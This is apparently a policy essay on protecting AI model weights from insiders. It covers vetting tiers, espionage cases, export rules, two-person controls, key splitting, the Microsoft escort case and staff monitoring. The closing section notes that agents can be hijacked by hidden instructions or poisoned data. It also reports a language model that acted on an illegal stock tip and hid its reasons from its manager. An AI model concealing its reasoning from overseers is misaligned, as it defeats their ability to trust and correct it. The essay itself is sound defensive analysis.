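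| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and more often at higher levels, with the shortest interval, 13 months, at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring raises a concern. Security, legal and personnel staff are supposed to share what they know and suspend access when the combined warning signs are serious enough, which didn't happen in Jack Teixeira's unit.

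The two criminal cases suggest how much this might help. Ding broke the kind of rules on foreign contacts and second jobs that apply from SenL-3 upwards. He had hidden months abroad, so he would probably have ignored a reporting rule too, but Google would have had grounds to dismiss him as soon as it found either job. If the OpenAI engineer had been at SenL-5, his first rescreening would have been in August 2026, the month before the recorder appeared, rather than in January 2027, as it would have been at SenL-1.

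Monitoring staff between checks matters more than how often the checks are repeated. For this reason, the American government has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with automated checks. A company can monitor its own systems continuously and see what an employee copies far better than the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can, but it has much less information about the employee's life outside work.

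Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the "strongest feasible" private approximation of a security clearance, but they doubt that it is strong enough for SL5 and list this first among their open questions. A company may need the government's help, which could come through classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement or a new law.

AI companies also have no outside adjudicator. The people who decide whether an engineer is trustworthy work for the same company as the manager who urgently wants to hire that engineer, whereas a government adjudicator has no project waiting for the applicant to start. The draft allows provisional access, with extra safeguards, while vetting continues, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to use this often.

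### What only a government can check

A private investigator can confirm a degree, search court records and company registers, run a credit check and talk to a former manager. Several kinds of evidence about foreign spies are normally available only to governments:

- Intelligence agencies may have seen the applicant meet a known foreign intelligence officer, or found their name in an intercepted message.
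- The FBI may be investigating the applicant, or somebody close to them, without either knowing it.
- Border and visa records show when someone entered or left the country and what they told officials about their work and family.
- Old clearance files record refusals, earlier lies and explanations that the applicant has since changed.
- Allied governments may share what they know about somebody who studied or worked there.

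The government can also punish lies more severely. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a private employer's form will usually just lose the job. Most private employers also can't use polygraphs, but this matters little because polygraphs work poorly in screening.

Government records have gaps too. They may contain little about an applicant who grew up abroad, which is why British officials normally want several years' residence in the UK before they clear someone. A check also cannot reveal that a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer afterwards.

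AI companies have been hiring people who know how governments vet staff. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Revelio Labs, a data firm cited by The Straits Times, calls counter-intelligence hiring a new phenomenon at leading AI companies. Most of the jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000. Former officials can recognise an attempt to befriend or blackmail an employee, but they no longer have access to government databases.

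Security teams may also have little power over senior executives. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, said that security teams "don't have a veto". Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive. A vetting scheme that excludes the chief executive leaves out someone who knows most of the company's plans.

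### Employment law

Most leading American AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports by outside investigators. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), the Act requires an employer to tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the applicant request a copy of the report.

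That is reasonable for an ordinary criminal record check, but awkward when the report concerns possible links to a foreign intelligence service, because a real agent could read it and learn what had aroused suspicion. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. In his view, a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

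Lyons has a point, but the right to a copy also protects innocent people. An investigator may confuse two people with the same name, or mistake a cousin's employer for the applicant's. Someone who never sees the report can't correct it. Even the Defense Department's draft clearance denials sometimes contain errors that its own lawyers have to catch.

Just Security suggests two ways around the problem. The government could do the sensitive part of the vetting itself, keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation about access. Alternatively, Congress could override the procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the state's other protections in place.

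The first option would give companies some of the information they can't get themselves. It would also make mistakes very hard to challenge, because neither the employee nor the employer would know the reason for a negative recommendation. A company would be very unlikely to give someone access to its weights against the government's advice, so the recommendation would in practice be binding. A fair version would need an appeal process, such as the hearing contractors can request when they are refused a clearance.

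### Landlords, contractors and chip vendors

An AI company can set conditions for its own employees, but many people near its models work for other companies. The cloud company employs the technicians and administrators, a landlord may employ the guards, and the server's manufacturer sends the field engineers. In a rented building, the AI company may not know their names.

Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on contracts. They want security requirements to pass from each supplier to its subcontractors, and sensitivity levels to cover outside developers as well as the company's own staff. A cloud company would then have to vet its technicians to an agreed standard and require the same of the firm that repairs its cooling system. This could work, since the Gladstone researchers found that data centre operators mostly do what their customers' contracts require.

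Contracts work less well when the customer has little bargaining power. A small cooling firm may refuse to put its engineers through a long questionnaire for one of its fifty clients, and a chip manufacturer with a long waiting list can also refuse. The customer also has to rely on each extra employer in the chain to do the checks properly and report problems, even if that employer could lose the contract by reporting them.

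The SL5 draft therefore requires visiting vendors to be escorted in the most sensitive areas, whatever their employer's background checks found. Escorting is probably the only realistic solution for someone who comes twice a year, but it doesn't suit a technician who works there every night.

In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre publish joint guidance for data centre owners and their customers, which covers risks from staff and suppliers as well as from the building and the network. More broadly, the authority advises organisations to assess the risk of each role, screen people before they start and keep paying attention to them afterwards. None of this gives a commercial data centre access to government vetting, which requires a sponsor.

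### Foreign staff and export rules

Vetting at AI companies also raises immigration questions. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. The share who are foreign nationals is lower, because many of these researchers have since become American citizens and others already were. In a separate count of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, 38% had earned their first degree in China.

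American export law already restricts what some staff may see. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The company may need a licence for this "deemed export". Chip manufacturers and defence firms have worked under this rule for decades, usually with a technology control plan that sets out who may see what, how the company screens them, and how it protects the technology and checks compliance.

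The rule is harder to apply to AI because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. If a foreign engineer tests whether an unreleased model will help someone build a chemical weapon, a detailed enough answer could count as controlled technology, which the engineer would then have received. Just Security recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a record of who opened which file would miss this kind of access.

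Licences can solve some cases. Exceptions let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese citizens. Each application covers one person, and the company has to keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Under separate rules for military technology, the government has a general policy of refusing licences for Chinese citizens. A company often can't know in advance which rules a model's answer will fall under, so it may have to keep Chinese citizens on its staff out of certain weapons tests altogether.

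The deemed-export rules don't closely match the risk of spying. Export law doesn't count lawful permanent residents (green card holders) as foreign persons. According to Mint, the OpenAI engineer is a permanent resident, so the rules would not have restricted his access, whatever a court decides about the recorder.

### Vetting by risk or excluding by nationality

Just Security argues for vetting people according to how much harm their access could do. Most foreign employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test models for weapons and hacking capabilities would get a closer review of their travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something like a security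 clearance investigation, with standards adapted from SEAD-4, and would then be vetted continuously.

The rules for military technology set a precedent by letting some organisations abroad give employees access without treating nationality alone as a bar, if the organisations screen those employees for substantive contacts with certain countries. An engineer who was born in China but left as a child and has no ties there would pass such a test, while one from a friendly country with a business partner in Beijing might fail.

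The Information reported, according to Just Security, that members of the Trump administration had floated a simpler rule that would bar foreign employees of American AI companies from accessing leading models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. Humans First, a campaign group that wants democratic control of AI, has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. Its chair, Amy Kremer, argued in remarks quoted by Mint that a spy can learn a great deal without stealing a model, such as what a company is working on and who its partners are. In those remarks, she called for putting national security first but did not ask for a ban.

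Critics sometimes underestimate the argument for excluding citizens of hostile states. A foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live under its control, and even a loyal employee may give in. Private vetters can't see most of the evidence of such threats. If a company can't reliably tell which of its engineers are under pressure, keeping all citizens of a hostile state away from the weights removes one route that the state could use. The American government applies a broader version of this reasoning when it limits clearances to its own citizens. Ding and the OpenAI engineer are also foreign citizens.

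But two cases, one of them unproven, are too few to show where the risk lies. In Jaros and colleagues' study, most of the offenders whose origin is known were born American citizens. Under a ban, a foreign intelligence service could still get secrets from Americans, as Moscow did from Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen. A ban would also remove a large part of the workforce that the companies' lead depends on, and Just Security warns that it would push researchers towards China, which actively recruits them. Nobody has measured how many would go, though the most sought-after researchers have plenty of other offers.

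The best policy probably differs by job. For an ordinary researcher, a ban has serious drawbacks and prevents little that closer supervision wouldn't. For the handful of people who can copy the weights, a company can be much stricter, because it needs to fill only a few such posts and a mistake could let someone steal the model.

### The events of June 2026

The Trump administration moved in both directions within a week. On 5 June 2026, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI and national security. Most of it concerns how quickly the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI, but two provisions relate to data centres and their staff.

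The first gave senior officials 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The plan should include new AI computing facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements", if Congress provides the money. The second gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats and making data centres more secure.

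Thiergart and colleagues thought SL5 might need this kind of government help, but it is only an offer. Vetting is one of the things the partnerships "may" include, so agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anybody. The memorandum creates no new legal power to investigate private employees and doesn't specify what would happen to someone who failed vetting.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It also had to end access for its own foreign employees, including any who had helped build the models.

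The Commerce Department lifted the requirement on 30 June after negotiations, and Anthropic began restoring access. The settlement covered only those two models. According to Just Security, the government could impose the same requirement on any company's next model, and the episode revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign staff.

The episode made vetting more valuable to the companies. A company that can show who has access to what, and how it checked them, can use those records in such a negotiation. Without them, it may have to shut everyone out, as Anthropic did with its users. But a letter that covers all foreign persons also covers those who have passed a check, so better vetting would help only if the government agreed to recognise it.

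### After the September and October deadlines

It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish the computing plan or name their partners, so the plan and the partnerships could both exist without the public knowing. The government's announcements that autumn dealt mainly with other problems.

In October, the president set up a Super Intelligence Force, using the administration's new name for AI. It has 120 days to report on AI risks. It will consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its first committees cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but none is specifically about vetting.

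The force is still well placed to take up the subject. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, whose office sets the rules for security clearances. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, runs the agency that sets standards for vetting other federal employees. After the force's first meeting, Clayton cited the OpenAI case and called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. He did not claim that a state was responsible for the recorder.

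On 16 October, three agencies, including NIST and the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes them as a guide to incidents in which the AI system itself breaks the rules. Some of the practices, such as giving each user or program as little access as possible, would also hinder a human thief.

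The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate prosecutions and other legal work on AI. Its targets include misuse of AI by foreign states, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecution may deter some thieves, but it comes after the theft, and the FBI can't arrest someone who has left for a country that won't extradite them. Ding had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing before his arrest in California.

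### Research insights

Ding copied documents he had permission to read, so he did not need to defeat an enclave. The OpenAI engineer, if the charge is true, did not need to either, because a recorder in a meeting room picks up what people say, which hardware encryption cannot protect.

In RAND's work on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that much of an AI company's advantage lies in research ideas, which its researchers carry in their heads. The company can lock its weights in an enclave and cap the data that leaves the building, but neither measure stops researchers from leaving with knowledge of which training methods worked and which failed. The main remaining protections are vetting and limits on who learns what.

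AI companies have been reluctant to impose such limits. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain the model weights.

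Many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely. Openness within a company is also useful because a colleague from another team may spot the flaw in an experiment. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. OpenAI has since put more effort into security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

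Dividing research into compartments would reduce what any one person can give away. It would also make vetting easier, since fewer people would need the most thorough checks. But it would slow research, and an AI company can't know in advance which conversations between researchers this would prevent.

Departing staff will lawfully take some knowledge with them. The SL5 draft restricts custodians of the weights after they leave, but California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. A former employee is barred from handing over trade secrets but will still remember which approaches failed, and it would be hard to prove in court that this knowledge had guided a new employer's research. A foreign company that wants to know how a model was trained may find it easier to offer a job to one of the researchers who trained it than to steal the information.

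## Rules that limit what one trusted person can do

Vetting lowers the chance that a company gives a powerful job to a spy or a thief. Some will still get through, and other employees will turn against the company years after joining. High-security sites therefore also limit what any member of staff can do alone.

A working enclave keeps the cloud administrator away from the model weights, but several other people still have dangerous access:

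| Who | What they could do | Rule that limits it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack technician | Attach a device to the memory bus | A second person is always present | The second person doesn't recognise the device |
| Firmware signer | Approve malicious firmware | Two people approve each signature | Both trust the engineer who wrote it |
| Holder of keys | Decrypt the weights | Each holder has only part of the key | Enough holders work together |
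| Author of approved software | Write a program that leaks the weights | Somebody else reviews it before signing | The reviewer misses the flaw |
| Keeper of the approved list | Add an attacker's chip or program | Two people approve each change | The second approves without looking |

The firmware signer is the hardest person to control, because they usually work for the chip's manufacturer and the AI company can't supervise them. The company can treat each update as unapproved until two of its own employees have tested it and added its hash to the key server's list. A chip running an unapproved update fails attestation and doesn't get the key to the weights. A well-hidden back door would probably still pass the company's tests.

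### Secure rooms

The SL5 Standard divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every machine with network access to the protected models must be in a Red Zone, and Black Zones have no connection to the models. Thiergart and colleagues base Red Zones on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' directive for secure rooms where staff handle the most sensitive intelligence.

The walls, floor and ceiling of such a room form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes or air ducts. The barrier must block enough sound to prevent eavesdropping from outside. Wireless devices are forbidden, and so are windows unless safety codes require them. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the secrets are in approved safes, and five minutes if they are out in the open. Running servers can't go into a safe, so an AI data centre would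 presumably have to meet the five-minute limit.

Every entrance and exit has an access control vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. People have to prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a badge and a fingerprint, and sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them. These checks also make it harder to use someone else's badge, as a colleague of Linwei Ding did at Google to hide Ding's absence.

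In the government's system, a government official decides whether a contractor's secure room meets ICD 705. The SL5 draft weakens this by giving the decision to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, who may be under pressure to open the building on time.

These rooms mainly keep outsiders from getting in or listening. A recorder like the one in OpenAI's conference room would work just as well in a soundproof room if an employee managed to carry it in.

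### Two people in the room

Two-person integrity means that nobody may be alone with a protected asset. Under the SL5 draft, only staff at SenL-5, the highest of its five sensitivity levels, may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs everything these visitors do.

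The rule would affect many more people than just technicians. The draft puts every place where staff can use the SL5 network inside a Red Zone, including remote offices. A researcher who only runs experiments on that network would need either SenL-5, the top level, or a constant escort. A company would be tempted to promote large numbers of people to SenL-5, which would make the level less selective. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens.

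The rule also takes a lot of staff. Keeping one pair in a room day and night requires 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time people, not counting holiday cover. A large data centre would need many pairs, because two people can't watch repairs in several halls at once.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has tried a similar rule. After Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, it began 40 security projects, including two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. By June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the riskiest projects and reported in August 2016 that the two-person controls were only partly in place. The auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of the four sites they visited.

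The NSA also had not fully introduced technology to monitor its administrators. It had taken privileged access away from some people who did not need it, but had not effectively reduced the total number who had it. It had not cut the number of employees who could move data on removable disks either. The SL5 design would also use removable disks to transfer large files between sites.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) notes that the published report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't judge how serious each gap was. But the NSA still had unlocked racks three years after one of the worst leaks in its history, even with a large security staff. An AI company that tried to introduce the same rules within six months would probably leave gaps too.

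### Two approvals for one command

Dual authorization applies the same principle to commands. If an engineer asks to copy the weights to an encrypted disk, the system holds the request until a second authorised person approves it. Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide which commands need a second approval, but emphasise those that affect the protected models or their keys. If a command affects the weights, one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. The draft describes this rule as especially important because private vetting is weak against a sophisticated state.

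The second approval adds little protection if the approver sees only a file's name. Approvers need to see exactly what the command will do and have enough time to check it. For new software, the system should also show the file's hash, so that nobody can swap the file after the review. The rule also has to cover the system that enforces it. Otherwise, one administrator could turn off the second approval, run the command and turn the approval back on.

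Waiting for another person can be dangerous in an emergency. The American standards agency NIST, whose guidance the SL5 draft builds on, tells organisations to consider this risk where safety requires an immediate response. A company could let one person shut down a machine or withdraw a key but require two to release anything. That would protect the weights from theft, but it would also let a single saboteur interrupt a training run.

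Nevo wants every interface to the weights, including the ones insiders use, to resist changes by one person. Nevo also recommends quarterly attack exercises in which government hackers use an insider's login. These exercises could show whether a company's two-person rule works in practice.

Two-person rules also protect employees, because someone who can't release the weights alone is a less useful target for a blackmailer. Nevo suggests that people who could undermine security on their own may one day need special protection.

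### Splitting a key

An encryption key is short enough for one person to write down, so a company may want to divide it among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that lets any k of n holders rebuild the key. This is better than cutting the key into pieces, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one would make the rest useless.

Suppose that the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to rebuild it. The company picks a random slope, here 3, and draws a line:

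y = 7 + 3x

Each person receives one point on the line. The first gets 10 (at x = 1), the second gets 13 (x = 2) and the third gets 16 (x = 3). If the first and third meet, they can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from 10, to x = 0, gives the key, 7. Someone with only one point can't find the key, because a line through that point could have any value at x = 0. To require three people, the company uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the key.

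The key is vulnerable when the holders rebuild it, because the whole key then exists on one machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and use it from then on without the other holders. Rebuilding it inside a hardware security module largely solves this problem. Some systems avoid rebuilding the key by having each holder's device do part of the calculation.

A company also has to decide how many people should hold shares and how many of them should be needed to rebuild the key. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that they are working for an attacker, willingly or not. If there are five holders and any three can rebuild the key, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 100,000. If each holder is also unreachable 10% of the time, the company will be unable to use the key about 1% of the time. Requiring all five would make theft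 even less likely, but the company would be unable to use the key 41% of the time.

### Fifty key holders

The numbers look worse if many people hold keys. Suppose there are 50, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised:

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

chance of at least two = 1 − 0.99^50 − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49 ≈ 9%

If any one of the 50 can use the key alone, the company has a 39% chance of employing someone who could give it away. Requiring two people cuts this to 9%, which is still far too high for a model that a state would spend $1 billion to steal. The two compromised holders might not know about each other, which would help the company, but a state that had recruited both could put them in touch.

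The calculation also assumes that recruiting one person doesn't change the chance of recruiting anyone else. In practice, people recruit others they know, as the Navy spy John Walker did with a friend, his brother and his son. A foreign state could also threaten a whole team at once, or deceive all its members with the same fake order from a manager.

The table below keeps each person's chance of being compromised at 1% but changes how the risk is spread. In the second column, the 50 people are 25 pairs of friends, and either both friends in a pair are compromised or neither is. In the third, they are ten teams of five, and either everyone on a team is compromised or no one is.

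| Compromised holders | Independent | Pairs of friends | Teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 9% | 22% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.015% | 0.2% | 10% |

Requiring two people doesn't reduce the risk if pairs of friends collude, and even requiring five doesn't help if whole teams do. Adding another approver from the same team helps a company less than choosing key holders who don't work together, have different managers and live in different places.

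Rotation makes it harder for accomplices to act together, which is why NIST recommends considering it for dual authorization. Suppose a data centre has two people on duty at a time, chosen at random from a pool of 50 for each shift. Two particular people will share a shift only once in 1,225 shifts on average, or about every 13 months if there are three shifts a day. A permanent pair could act on their first shift. Random selection also makes it hard for an outsider to know whom to bribe for a given shift.

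Even with rotation, accomplices who wait long enough will eventually be paired, and rotation doesn't help if they can swap shifts. For approvals on a screen, the software has to choose the second person, because if the first person could choose, two accomplices would choose each other.

### Escorts and the Microsoft case

An escort watches someone who is not trusted to be alone. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires an escort for anyone who enters a Top Secret area and isn't on the list for unescorted access. It also requires a log of the visit in case of a later investigation. Escorts work well when a visitor wanders into the wrong room or photographs a screen, but much less well when the visitor is doing technical work that the escort doesn't understand.

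In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had relied on such escorts for nearly a decade. The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft wanted to use its engineers in other countries, including China. It therefore hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts" for those engineers. The data was unclassified, though some of it directly supported military operations.

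When a system needed maintenance, a Microsoft engineer in China joined a video call with an escort in the United States, briefly described the work and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's cloud with little inspection. One contractor had a team of about 50 escorts, who dealt with Microsoft's engineers in China hundreds of times a month.

A job advertisement for escorts offered pay from $18 an hour. It required a Secret clearance but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a program named as a harmless repair did something malicious, though the damage it could do was limited.

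Microsoft replied that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data, that escorts received training, and that it used automated code checks and reviewed requests internally. Those measures may have stopped some attacks. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers attacked the government, but nobody has ruled it out, and the escorts would have had trouble noticing an attack.

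The clearance gave the department some reason to think the escorts were loyal, but it didn't show whether they could read code. NIST had already said in its maintenance guidance that escorts should be technically qualified, but Microsoft's arrangement depended on hiring people who knew less than the engineers they watched. Anyone able to check the commands properly could have done much of the work themselves. Indy Crowley, the manager who promoted the escort plan to the government, said Microsoft had rejected having Americans maintain the whole system because of the cost.

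The government had also failed to notice the problem. In the security plan it submitted in 2025, Microsoft mentioned "escorted access" but not foreign engineers or China. Senior defence officials said they had never heard of the arrangement.

Microsoft responded within days and stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. In September 2025, the department banned personnel in China and other adversarial countries from working on its cloud systems, and required escorts to be "technically qualified" in the technology they supervise. Cloud companies must now log the identities of the escort and the person escorted, that person's country, and every command and changed setting.

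In December, Congress put the ban into law, naming Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. ProPublica reports that the law also covers indirect access and requires yearly briefings to Congress on whether the controls work. ProPublica describes a ban on people based in those countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes one on their citizens, which could include those living in the United States.

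The department also ordered an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security, but later declined to say whether the investigation had found anything. Microsoft confirmed that it had used similar escorts in a separate government cloud, but would not say whether it would keep using escorts at all.

The ban removes the engineers who worried Congress most, but requiring qualified escorts deals better with the underlying problem, because a bribed engineer in a friendly country could send the same malicious command and an unqualified escort would still paste it in.

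An AI data centre would face this problem whenever a manufacturer's field engineer came to repair a server. SenL-5 staff, who are the custodians of the weights, may not know what belongs on a server's main board or inside a cooling controller. The best escort would be a technician who does similar repairs and has photographs of how the parts should look. Signed firmware and an inspection afterwards would catch some of what the escort missed.

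### Monitoring staff

Companies also watch what staff do on their computers, and the SL5 draft calls for closer monitoring at higher sensitivity levels. Software can flag people who log in at strange hours, open files unrelated to their work or copy far more than usual. Google eventually caught Ding this way.

It is hard to find out how well such software works. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) reviewed AI systems for finding insiders at nuclear facilities. They found that known cases are so rare that developers have to test their systems on substitute measures, which may not reflect performance in real use. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well the software would work at a particular company.

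Even very accurate software would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose it watches 200 employees for 250 working days a year and wrongly flags an honest employee on one day in a thousand:

false alarms per year = 200 × 250 × 0.001 = 50

If the software raises 50 false alarms a year and flags the one thief on the staff once, only 1 alarm in 51 is real. A security team could investigate that many alarms properly. If the software wrongly flagged each person on one day in a hundred, there would be 500 false alarms a year, or two every working day, and the team would soon start dismissing them after a glance. The threshold for an alarm is hard to set at AI companies because researchers often move huge files and change projects for good reasons.

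Investigators may also trust the software too much. Baweja and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people rely on AI systems even when the systems are wrong, and warn that a false alarm can damage an employee's reputation and career. They recommend using AI only to support human decisions. The person making the decision should be able to explain it, which is difficult if the software gives a risk score without reasons.

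The evidence on morale is mostly indirect. Members of Jack Teixeira's unit withheld what they knew because they feared that security officials would overreact. If employees expect every report to end a colleague's career, they are less likely to report one who seems to be in trouble, and the company loses warnings that software can't replace. Martin and Mercer argue that high trust benefits an organisation in many ways beyond security. Monitoring staff so closely that they stop trusting the company may therefore cancel some of the security it adds.

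NIST also says personnel records can be useful, because conflicts with colleagues and long-running resentment sometimes precede insider crimes. But it warns that using these records could raise serious privacy concerns, and wants lawyers involved. A company can reduce the harm by telling staff what it monitors, limiting who sees the results, and investigating alarms before accusing anyone. For example, it could pause someone's access to the weights for a day while a colleague checks the logs, without telling the whole team that the person is a suspect.

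Monitoring also gives power to the people who run it. An administrator who can edit the logs can erase the record of their own actions, so the logs should go to a system that the administrator can't change. The monitoring team needs oversight too, because it knows which actions trigger an alarm.

### AI agents with staff permissions

Some insiders may be AI agents. An agent that repairs servers or reviews code needs many of the permissions of the employee who would otherwise do the job, but it has no criminal record, debts or former managers to check. Martin and Mercer argue that such an agent fits the definition of an insider because the organisation trusts it with access it could use to cause harm. An outsider could also turn it against the company with hidden instructions or poisoned training data. In one experiment Martin and Mercer describe, a language model acted on an illegal stock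 tip and then hid its reasons from its manager, though they caution that it may not have intended to deceive as a person would. A company can test an agent before giving it access, but the result may not hold after an update or in a situation the test didn't cover. The rules for human staff are therefore more useful here than vetting. Under those rules, the agent gets only the access its task requires, its commands go into a log it can't alter, and a person must approve anything that affects the weights. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for that person because both copies are likely to have the same flaws and fall for the same tricks.
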